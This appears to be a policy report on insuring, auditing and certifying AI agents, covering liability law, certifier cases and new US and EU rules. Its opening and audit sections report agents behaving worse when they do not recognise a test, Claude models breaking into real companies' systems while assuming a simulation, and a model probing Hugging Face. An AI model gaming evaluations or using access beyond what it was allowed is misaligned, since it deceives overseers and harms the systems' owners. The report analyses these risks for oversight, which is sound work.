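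Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in 1% of real tasks of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 3,000 tests, it would mistake about 300 for real tasks and fail about three of them. The tester would measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true one. If the agent failed no tests, which has a 5% chance of happening, the tester would report, by the usual calculation, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The 300 tests it did not recognise only justify saying that the rate is below 1%. Running another 30,000 tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the wrong rate.

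A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests whose instructions said the setting was simulated. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned behaviour. A model's belief about whether its surroundings are real can evidently change how much harm it does, and an insurer should not assume that the belief will be correct.

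A tester can deal with part of the problem by running the same task with and without signs that it is a test. If the agent behaves worse without the signs, the reported score is too optimistic. Samples of the agent's real work are better evidence, though they contain few rare failures. Limits on an agent's permissions help whether or not it believes it is being tested, which is another reason for a certifier to give them more weight than test scores.

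### What deeper access could add

In January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face breach, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that would reach beyond released products. They argued that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, so auditors should also examine the developer's internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and internal records, and would interview staff.

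They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for developers of advanced AI. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

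With second-level access, an auditor visiting OpenAI in June could have asked for the activity records of agents under test, checked which outside systems they had contacted, and asked staff which people would receive an alarm. These checks might well have revealed the probing of Hugging Face, but only if the auditor thought to ask for the records and OpenAI had kept them in a usable form. Deeper access could also help an auditor judge whether the model recognises tests. The auditor could compare how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary work inside the company, or search the training data for scenarios that resemble the tests.

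Even the fourth level would not fully cover this problem, because that level addresses deception by the company. If a model behaves differently under test, the results would mislead both the auditor and an honest developer.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if an auditor's conclusion assumes that research agents have no route to the internet, an insurance policy could require the developer to report any change to that arrangement.

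Such audits would be expensive, but premiums from large policies could cover them. A $2 billion catastrophe policy of the kind Trout proposes would bring in $20 million a year at a premium of 1% of the limit. A $5 million audit would take a quarter of that, a smaller share than boiler insurers spent on inspection.

### How insurers charge for what they cannot estimate

When an insurer can't estimate a risk well, it can add a surcharge, limit what it will pay, or exclude the loss. This choice matters a lot when policyholders share a foundation model.

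An insurer that sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, expects ten losses a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, even a year bad enough to occur only once in 200 years brings about 19 claims, so the insurer needs about $20 million.

Now suppose half of each customer's risk comes from a single defect in a model they all use. Each customer has a 0.5% chance of a separate loss, and there is a 0.5% chance that the defect causes a loss for every customer. The expected cost is still $10 million a year. But 0.5% is one in 200, so the one-in-200 year can now cost about $1 billion.

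The insurer is unlikely to learn this from its claims. The chance of going 20 years without the shared defect is about 90% (0.995²⁰). During those years its claims would average $5 million a year, and it might decide that it had been charging twice what it needed to. The one-in-200 test is also very sensitive to the estimated chance of the defect. If that chance were 0.4% instead of 0.5%, with customers' own risks making up the difference, the figure would fall from $1 billion to about $15 million. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI defect to within a tenth of a percentage point, so an insurer should consider the size of the shared loss as well as its estimated probability.

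Suppose the insurer must hold enough capital to pay claims in a one-in-200 year, and each dollar of capital above its expected claims costs it 8 cents a year. If losses were independent, it would charge about $10,800 per policy before expenses. With the shared defect, the premium depends on how much the insurer promises to pay for losses the defect causes.

| Promise if the shared defect strikes | Expected claims per year | One-in-200 year | Premium per policy |
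|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every customer in full | $10 million | $1 billion | $89,000 |
| Pays at most $100 million in total | $5.5 million | $105 million | $13,500 |
| Pays nothing | $5 million | $12 million | $5,600 |

Few customers would pay $89,000 a year to remove a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Leung and colleagues conclude more generally that a premium high enough to cover the largest shared loss would exceed what customers are willing to pay. The $100 million limit brings the premium close to an ordinary one, but each customer would receive only about a tenth of its loss when the model failed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model suppliers while those losses remain uninsurable. This exclusion protects the insurer and makes the policy cheap, but it also removes cover for the failure that a small business can do least to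 prevent.

The contract must also define what counts as one loss. If a faulty update makes a retailer's agent pay 40,000 wrong refunds of $50 each, the retailer loses $2 million. With a deductible of $10,000 per loss, the insurer owes $1.99 million if the refunds count as one loss and nothing if they count as 40,000. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that policies specify what makes losses count as one, such as a shared model version or update.

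An insurer can also spread its customers across suppliers. If three suppliers each served a third of the 1,000 customers, and each had its own 0.5% chance of a defect, the worst likely loss would fall from $1 billion to about $333 million, although losses would come about three times as often. If certificates recorded which model each agent runs on, the insurer could add up its exposure to each supplier. But the benefit depends on suppliers failing independently. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by their models within ten days of each other, which suggests that competing models may share some weaknesses.

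Some shared losses do not involve a common supplier. RAND's examples include an attack that works on many different AI systems and what it calls a legal shock, in which a ruling suddenly makes a widespread practice unlawful. If a court decided that a common method of screening job applicants was discriminatory, companies might face claims whichever supplier's software they used, even if their certificates noted no problems.

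In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests having insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as the federal government has made them do for terrorist attacks. Each insurer would have to work out which of its policies would pay out on the same day, using information it already holds or can ask for. The exercise would not show how likely a disaster is, and it would miss any scenario that nobody thought of.

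### Layers of cover, as in nuclear power

Nuclear power offers a precedent for losses too large for one insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operators of each American nuclear site carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds about $15 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to the total from these two sources, and Congress must decide how to handle any further losses.

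When the arrangement began in 1957, insurers could offer only $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. Operators' commitments to contribute later replaced most of the government's share. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, so operators have never had to pay into the second layer. Private cover can therefore grow if the government carries the largest losses at first, but it is still unknown whether the second layer would work.

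Trout proposes a $2 billion limit for each leading AI developer, which is four times the first layer of nuclear insurance. The limit is still only 2% of the $100 billion catastrophe that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers. Such a catastrophe could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

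A second layer modeled on nuclear insurance would be harder to build. Suppose five developers each had $2 billion of insurance and agreed to share the cost of a larger accident. To match the nuclear total of about $15.5 billion, each would owe another $2.7 billion, or 17 times what nuclear operators owe per reactor. The developer that caused the accident might be bankrupt, and the other four might be losing customers at the same time. Sharing would still give developers a strong reason to watch one another's safety, since each would pay for the others' mistakes.

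The nuclear law also makes it easy to decide who pays, because it directs claims to the reactor's operator even if a supplier was at fault. Trout favours a similar rule for AI. The rule would suit an attack by a developer's own model, as in the Hugging Face case. It would be less fair when a customer had given an agent dangerous permissions against the developer's advice, and it could make such customers careless.

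Other sources of money also have problems. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money if a defined event occurs, such as a hurricane above a certain strength. Leung and colleagues note that AI has no accepted measure comparable to hurricane strength. A model that gives subtly wrong answers for a month could cost customers far more than one that is offline for a day. The researchers expect supplier indemnities and the use of several models to come first, then mutual insurers, and finally a government backstop. A government may need to see a large loss before it acts, which would leave the victims of that loss without cover.

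### The case for compulsory insurance

Voluntary insurance does little about developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up with $5 million of assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the start-up can lose only its $5 million, so its expected loss is $50,000. A safeguard that costs $200,000 and halves the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the start-up only $25,000, so the start-up has no financial reason to buy it.

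The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, by Weil and co-authors, recommended compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims need not prove carelessness, and looser rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars. If the start-up had to insure the full $100 million at an accurate price, the safeguard would cut its premium by about $500,000, and buying the safeguard would be an easy decision. Victims would also be more likely to be compensated.

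This argument holds only if the insurer can see the safeguard. Otherwise, the premium stays the same and the start-up saves nothing by being careful, not even the $25,000. Compulsory insurance therefore makes good certificates more valuable, but it also makes lenient ones more dangerous, because a company that must buy insurance has a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

A legal requirement to carry insurance would help with adverse selection by keeping careful companies in the market, but it could force them to subsidise careless ones. It would also let insurers decide who may operate. If no insurer offered the required limit, the law would amount to a ban, which might be right for a system that could cause enormous harm but would be a poor result for a company selling appointment software whose insurer was merely unsure how to price it. Most of the specialist policies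 described so far have limits of $50 million or less, so a law that demanded $100 million now would stop some harmless businesses along with the dangerous ones.

For this reason, Trout's narrower requirement, limited to catastrophes and to a few developers with the money to pay, looks more practical as a first step. The proposal by Weil and his co-authors would reach more of the companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, but insurers would need to judge many more applicants, probably with the help of certificates. Brundage and colleagues suggest a milder measure, under which governments would buy advanced AI only from developers with explicit cover for AI risks. A developer that could not find such cover would lose a contract but could stay in business.

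## What a certificate proves in a negligence case

A liability insurer pays for harm only when the law holds its customer responsible. A certificate can therefore save the insurer money without making anyone safer. Suppose certified companies cause 100 disputed losses of $100,000 each, and courts would normally hold the companies liable for 60 of them. If the certificates reduce that number to 45, the insurer saves $1.5 million, even though the companies' AI agents did just as much harm. Whether a certificate has that effect in court depends on the kind of claim and on what the certifier checked.

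### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence claim, a person generally has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take enough care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The required level of precaution, called the standard of care, is usually described as what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances. This standard doesn't require a retailer to prevent every mistake, so if its AI agent gives a customer bad advice despite sensible tests and close monitoring, a negligence claim should fail, though the customer may have another claim under contract or consumer law.

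Under strict product liability, a manufacturer or seller pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. If one lamp socket in a million leaves the factory with a loose contact and starts a fire, proof of excellent inspections is no defence. Claims about a product's design are less strict. Courts in many American states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which makes the manufacturer's choices and tests relevant.

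These rules apply less clearly to AI software. American courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that the Restatement on product liability covers "tangible personal property", while the one on negligence covers actors whose conduct creates a risk. An AI agent is neither a tangible object nor a legal person that anyone can sue, so a claimant has to persuade the court to treat the software as a product, or find a careless decision by one of the companies behind it. The claim is easier to make when the software is inside a physical product. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026).

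### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. The owners of the barges and the coal argued that the tugs should have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, and would have done so if their captains had heard the weather forecasts. The captains had brought their own radio receivers, but they didn't work. The tugs' owner had not supplied receivers, and only one company on that coast did.

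In *The Tj Hooper* (1932), the appeal court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the Weather Bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of the morning forecast, and the *Montrose*'s captain admitted that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening forecast. The barges' owner shared the blame because the barges leaked and their pumps failed.

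Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, and he noted that the industry had no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. An AI company that tests its agents once a year therefore has a better defence if all its competitors do the same than if they are divided, but it could still lose.

A federal statute on ships' radios did not help the tug owner either, because it covered transmitters, which a ship uses to call for help, and the tugs had needed receivers. Similarly, a company can meet every requirement of a security standard and get no defense from it against a claim about bad advice.

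### Passing and failing a standard

American courts usually treat compliance with private standards, including those of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), as evidence that a company took care, much as Hand treated custom. A jury may find that evidence convincing, but compliance is seldom a complete defence unless a statute makes it one.

A certificate's weight as evidence depends on how closely what the certifier examined matches what went wrong. Suppose a retailer's AI agent obeys a hidden instruction in an email and sends out customers' addresses. A certificate based on last month's prompt-injection tests would help the retailer considerably, but an ISO 42001 certificate, or a SOC 2 report that excluded the agent, would help very little.

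A certificate may be a better defence against a claim of misleading customers than against a claim of negligence. In a California case about chicken labelled as humanely raised, a judge remarked, in a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, that the claimant had found no case holding a producer liable for misrepresentation because the third-party standard it met was lax. By that reasoning, a company that truthfully advertises an AIUC-1 certificate has not misled anyone, even if the standard is weak. But a court could still find the company negligent if a careful company would have done more than the standard required.

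Failing to meet a standard is also evidence of negligence rather than proof, because the company may be able to show that it used a different precaution that worked as well. Breaking a safety statute is more serious, because many states treat the violation as negligence in itself. A private standard can have the same force when a legislature or city adopts it, as many did with electrical codes.

Audits can produce evidence against the company that paid for them. Suppose a SOC 2 Type 2 report records that engineers released five of 25 sampled software changes without approval, and a few months later another unapproved change causes a data leak. The claimant's lawyer has a dated document showing that management knew about the problem. A company that never had an audit would have no such document, though it would have to explain why it never checked. Companies therefore have some reason to prefer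 short reports with few details, even though their insurers need those details.

### The price of one more test

Hand turned his reasoning into a formula in 1947 in another barge case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, B should be compared with the reduction in P × L.

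Suppose a company has updated its certified agent and could pay $40,000 for a retest and the repairs that would follow. Without them, the agent has a 3% chance of causing a $5 million loss over the next year, an expected loss of $150,000. The retest and repairs would cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $50,000. Spending $40,000 would therefore prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so a court could find the company negligent for skipping the retest even if the certificate did not require one.

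The formula counts harm to everyone, not only to the company. If the company expected to pay just $1 million of the $5 million, because most victims would never sue, the retest would save it only $20,000. It would have a financial reason to skip a test that the law expects it to run.

Under the formula, a company can also skip a precaution without being negligent. If a second retest would cost $40,000 and cut the chance of loss from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent only $25,000 of expected harm. The company could reasonably stop after the first retest, even if its standard required two.

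In a real case, nobody would know that the chances were 3% and 1%. The retest is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of loss by at least 0.8 percentage points, and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether it does. Jurors also hear the evidence after the loss, when the loss tends to look more predictable than it was. Records made before the loss are therefore valuable to the defence. A report in which the certifier called the update minor and explained why would be better evidence than an expert's opinion two years later.

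The claimant must also show that the retest would probably have prevented the loss. A retest that cuts the chance of a loss from 3% to 1% prevents two of every three such losses, so a court could reasonably conclude that it would have prevented this one. If the retest cut the chance only to 2%, skipping it would still be careless, since it would prevent $50,000 of expected harm for $40,000. But it would prevent only one loss in three, so the claimant might lose unless the records showed that the test would have found this particular fault.

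### When a voluntary standard becomes the minimum

A standard can influence courts well before any legislature adopts it. Suppose hospitals and banks start to insist on AIUC-1, insurers offer certified vendors better terms, and most vendors of customer-service agents obtain it. When an uncertified vendor's agent causes harm, the claimant's lawyer will ask why the vendor did not run the quarterly tests its competitors ran. The jury may regard those tests as ordinary care, even though the vendor never agreed to the standard. In the tugboat case, a minority practice was enough. Hand wrote that where some had thought radios necessary, the court could at least say they were right.

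AIUC would then help determine what the law requires of companies that never bought its certificates or insurance. UL's standards also spread through private demand, but states and cities voted on the codes that made them binding, whereas nobody votes on AIUC-1. The security leaders who advise on it mostly work for large companies that buy agents, and they may ask for precautions that small vendors would have to pay for. AIUC has a reason to require more tests, because it earns money from testing, and a reason not to make them too hard, because it also earns money from issuing certificates.

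Courts can limit this influence, since they can reject a standard for being too strict as well as too lenient. A small vendor whose agent only gives out opening hours could argue that quarterly tests cost more than they would save. But it would have to pay lawyers and experts to make that argument, and many vendors would find it cheaper to buy the certificate.

A vague standard gives courts little to apply. Two vendors with refund caps of $200 and $5,000 can both meet AIUC-1, so a jury would have to decide whether $5,000 was careless. An outdated standard is riskier for a company that relies on it. A company that followed only the 2017 SOC 2 criteria might never have tested for prompt injection, which any competent security engineer now knows about. A court could find that company negligent even though it met the criteria, just as Hand held the tug owners liable even though they followed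 industry custom.

Scholars disagree about how much courts should defer to an industry's customs. Richard Epstein, an American law professor, argued in 1992 that custom should generally set the standard of care between parties who deal with each other by contract. He reasoned that they know their business better than a judge does, and that a customer who wants more protection can pay for it. His argument is stronger for a bank that buys an AI agent and negotiates over its tests than for a stranger whose data the agent leaks. It also applies to the tugboat case, since the tugs' owner had a contract with the barges' owner. Deferring to custom might not have changed the result in that case, because the trial judge, unlike Hand, had found that almost all tugs carried radios.

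Trout thinks negligence is the wrong test for AI catastrophes. He favours strict liability, which would make developers pay whether or not they were careless, so that insurers concentrate on the technology instead of on legal defences. His precedent is workers' compensation, which made American employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault from the 1910s. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, but machinery also improved in those years, so it's unclear how much the liability rule contributed. Weil and his co-authors also favour strict liability for some AI harms. For catastrophes too large to insure, they would expand punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to the victim.

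Under either proposal, a certificate would lose most of its value as a legal defence. An insurer would still want one if it predicted how often an agent causes harm, but would no longer pay for one whose only use was to persuade juries.

Mukherjee and Chang would keep the existing rules but have courts examine an AI system's safety architecture, such as its built-in limits, as a sign of how much care the people behind it took. Certifiers who record an agent's permissions could supply such evidence. If a certifier's report shows that the agent could pay any refund without approval, the court can ask who allowed this and why.

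### Suing the certifier

In January 1963 a fire extinguisher exploded in an apartment building in Arlington, Virginia, and injured Allen Hempstead, who was helping to put out a fire. UL had listed the manufacturer's extinguishers as meeting its requirements. Hempstead sued the manufacturer and UL, accusing UL of carelessly approving a dangerous design. UL asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial because it had no contract with him.

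The judge refused in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (Steel, 1967), although he found no earlier decision on whether a testing company was liable to someone in Hempstead's position. He relied on a Restatement rule that anyone who carelessly provides a service that protects other people, and so increases the risk of physical harm, can be liable to the person who gets hurt. UL's listing had helped to sell the extinguisher, since the county's fire code allowed officials to accept equipment based on that listing. UL argued that it tested products against its own requirements and did not approve designs, but Steel dismissed this as "straining at words".

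Steel assumed for the sake of argument that UL had been careless, but did not find that it had been. UL blamed the explosion on the manufacturer's poor brazing. Steel also compared the actual risk with the risk if UL had done its work properly, which favours claimants. Even if UL was careless, the extinguisher may have been no more dangerous than if nobody had tested it.

Two years later, a California court reached a similar result in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (Ault, 1969). Ms Hanberry bought a pair of shoes because they carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal, and she slipped on her kitchen floor the same day. The court held that a publisher that endorses a product for money must use ordinary care in doing so. The seal promised only a replacement or refund, but that did not limit what an injured customer could claim. However, the court refused to make the publisher strictly liable,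 because the publisher had at most examined samples and could not answer for every pair. This ruling also came before trial, so nobody had yet proved that the shoes were unsafe.

Few claimants have been able to use the decision. Almost two decades later, the California Court of Appeal noted in *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987) that the decision was still the only reported California case to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine. The decision also applies only to claimants who were physically injured. The law firm Severson & Werson explains that the claim over humanely raised chicken failed for this reason, and that people who lose only money must use a narrower rule, which protects only those the certifier intended to inform.

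Most losses from office AI agents are financial, so AI certifiers would usually face the narrower rule. An insurer that relies on a certificate should therefore ask the certifier to name the insurer as an intended user. After paying a claim, an insurer can often take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but that right may be worth little if the customer's contract with the certifier limits damages to the certification fee.

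### The PIP breast implants

The largest case against a certifier concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004. PIP had been filling many of its implants with a cheaper, unauthorised gel since late 2002. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Thousands of women then sued TÜV Rheinland, which could still pay damages.

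TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it, and the criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. The EU's Court of Justice largely accepted this in 2017, ruling that a certifier of medical devices has no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. However, a certifier with evidence of a possible problem must take all the steps needed to investigate (Jones Day, 2019).

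PIP's purchasing records contained such evidence. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department that November. TÜV replied that comparing purchases with output was complicated because PIP used and stocked many raw materials, and that an auditor had no reason to try without a warning sign. The court considered the mismatch itself an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. An AI auditor who saw 10,000 refunds in a payment log but only 2,000 in the approval log would be in a similar position.

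The claims have moved slowly. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the award at €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that a ruling in early 2023 gave 13 women an average of €16,555. At that average, compensation for all 13,456 women would total about €223 million.

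In May 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned parts of several judgments but upheld the principle that the certifier could be liable. It found that the Aix court had contradicted itself by blaming TÜV for implants sold since April 2001, before the fraud began. The gel figures were already suspicious in 2004, so in a companion case the Cour de cassation (2023) rejected a ruling that TÜV could not have been expected to make surprise visits before September 2006. It sent the disputed parts to the appeal court in Lyon. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that a lawyer for about 15,000 victims welcomed the outcome.

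The court applied the same principle on 31 January and 5 June 2024. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, summarise this principle as liability for failing to make inspections that the circumstances called for and that could have revealed the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites the two rulings. How much TÜV will finally pay is still uncertain, and the company has pointed out that it could appeal against the Lyon judgments as well.

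A certifier's own losses can evidently be correlated. TÜV's auditors missed one discrepancy at one customer, and more than 13,000 people won claims. A firm that certifies a popular AI agent could likewise face many claims after one careless test, so an insurer that relies on its certificates should ask how much liability cover the firm has.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The revised directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied as part of a business.

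Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. A retailer whose AI agent pays wrong refunds has no claim, and neither does a customer who only loses money. The rules will therefore affect insurers of robots, cars and medical software far more than insurers of office agents. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a companion proposal on negligence claims over AI, so those claims still depend on national law.

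A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A voluntary certificate may help a manufacturer show that its product was safe, but it doesn't create a presumption in the manufacturer's favour. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has a plausible case, and presume a defect if it refuses. That evidence could well include test reports the manufacturer commissioned for its certificate.

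Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Suppose a company launches a household robot in January 2027 with an accurate safety certificate, and an update in June 2028 makes the robot fail to notice small children. The company is liable for the resulting injuries even though the certificate was correct. It is also liable if it allowed its AI supplier to send the faulty update. It would have a good defence if it had supplied a safe update and the owner never installed it.

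Claims usually expire ten years after the product went on sale, but a substantial modification restarts the period. If a 2032 update changes what the robot does and creates a new hazard, someone it injures could have until 2042 to sue over that version. A company that substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's involvement takes on the manufacturer's liability.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict the defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not industry practice. If researchers had already published the attack that made a robot dangerous, its manufacturer could not use this defence by showing that the certifier had not tested for that attack.

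## Laws that give a certificate legal weight

Under ordinary negligence law, a jury decides how much weight to give a certificate. A legislature can change this, for example by capping what a certified company owes or by making an injured person's case harder to prove. Several states and members of Congress have considered such rules for AI, and two older American laws give some evidence of how such rules work.

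### The SAFETY Act and Ohio's data-security defence

After the attacks of September 2001, companies that made bomb detectors or guarded stadiums feared that a single failure could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which CSIS cites as a precedent for AI. Under the act, a seller gives the Department of Homeland Security evidence that its product or service works. If the department approves the product or service, it sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and the seller cannot owe more than that amount after a terrorist attack.

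Suppose a company that screens stadium visitors must carry $50 million of insurance, and an attacker gets past its screening and causes $300 million of harm. The company's insurers pay at most $50 million, and the victims must recover the other $250 million or more from someone else or go without. Sellers that pass a stricter review also get a presumption against liability, which victims can overcome only by proving that the seller deceived the department. The approval lapses if the seller changes the technology significantly.

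The department has approved many hundreds of products and services, but courts have hardly tested the protection. The protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism. After a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM Resorts argued that the Act protected it because it had used an approved security firm. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court ruled on the argument. The approvals show that sellers want the protection, but they don't show that it makes anyone safer.

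Under Ohio's 2018 data-protection law, a company that suffers a data breach has a defence against claims of careless security if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the publisher revises the framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Neither the government nor anyone else has to certify the company beforehand, so it must prove in court that it followed the framework. Like Travelers' customer ICS, it may discover only then that its controls had a gap.

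Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021. Connecticut passed a weaker law the same year that protects companies only from punitive damages. There is little public evidence that the Ohio defence has decided many cases or improved security. Companies may settle before a judge considers it, and it does not apply to claims for breach of contract.

### Four measures for AI

The newer AI measures rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems or their developers. Connecticut and California have enacted laws on IVOs, while the measures in Ohio and Congress are still proposals. Virginia has ordered a study.

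| | Connecticut (law) | Ohio (bill) | California (law) | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The IVO proposes a level and a state department approves it | The IVO proposes a level and the attorney general approves it | The law sets no level; a state agency identifies standards | Congress: a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk |
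| Who writes the tests | The IVO | The IVO | The IVO, under the agency's criteria | The IVO, under federal minimum requirements |
| Who pays the verifier | Not stated | Not stated; the attorney general must write conflict-of-interest rules | The company it assesses may pay, but not according to the result | The developer, according to Weil |
| What happens after a system changes | The IVO reassesses material changes and suspends verification if necessary | The company must report changes that affect the risk, and the IVO keeps monitoring | Not stated | The Commerce Department defines which changes need a new risk assessment |
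| What an injured person must prove | The ordinary case; the defendant can show the jury its verification | The ordinary case, and also that listed misconduct caused the injury | The ordinary case; an audit is relevant but not conclusive | The licensing rules do not address injury claims |

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026), also known as Public Act 26-100, creates a pilot in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. The relevant section takes effect on 1 October 2027, although CSIS gives the starting date as July 2027. The pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

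Under the Connecticut Act, each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. This gives the state a smaller role than Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, suggested when it described the programme as checking AI products against safety standards set by the state. An applicant that wanted a lot of customers could propose an easy target, and the department would need enough expertise to notice. The Act provides no new money for this, since the department must run the pilot "within available appropriations".

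The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of Senate Bill 5 summarises an earlier version of the pilot, which would have checked compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Public Act 26-100 appears to have repealed that version. The new one should be more useful to insurers, because a measured rate of injuries or damage is a better guide to future claims than legal compliance is. However, the department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins, and few injury cases will have reached a verdict by then.

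Ohio's proposal would give verification much more legal force. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have the attorney general license IVOs for specific risks and, where relevant, specific markets. A company sued over a verified system would initially be presumed not liable. A House committee held two hearings in March 2026, and Fathom testified in favour at the second, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The bill was still in committee in August. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which estimates the cost of bills, expects it to affect very few civil cases at first.

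An IVO in Ohio could change its tests as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to object. This would let the IVO respond quickly to a new kind of attack, but it would also let it relax its tests and verify products under the weaker tests for months before anyone stopped it. Those products would apparently still have the presumption, because under the bill it depends only on whether a licensed IVO had verified the product when the injury happened.

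### What happened to California's shield

Weil wrote in July 2026 that California's SB 813 had failed, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, after legislators had removed the liability shield that Weil was criticising.

Successive versions of California's SB 813 offered AI developers less legal protection. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. A later version offered a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm, which is close to how American courts already treat private standards.

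Legislators also narrowed what the audits cover. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. The final law refers instead to the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, which seems much closer to a SOC 2 audit. An IVO must be able to assess a system's risks, but an insurer can't assume that every audit under the law tests what the system does.

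The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed the bill together with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

Of the three states, only California addresses the verifier's fee directly. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Underwriters Laboratories had the same rule. But a developer can still choose a more lenient IVO the next year.

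### The federal bill

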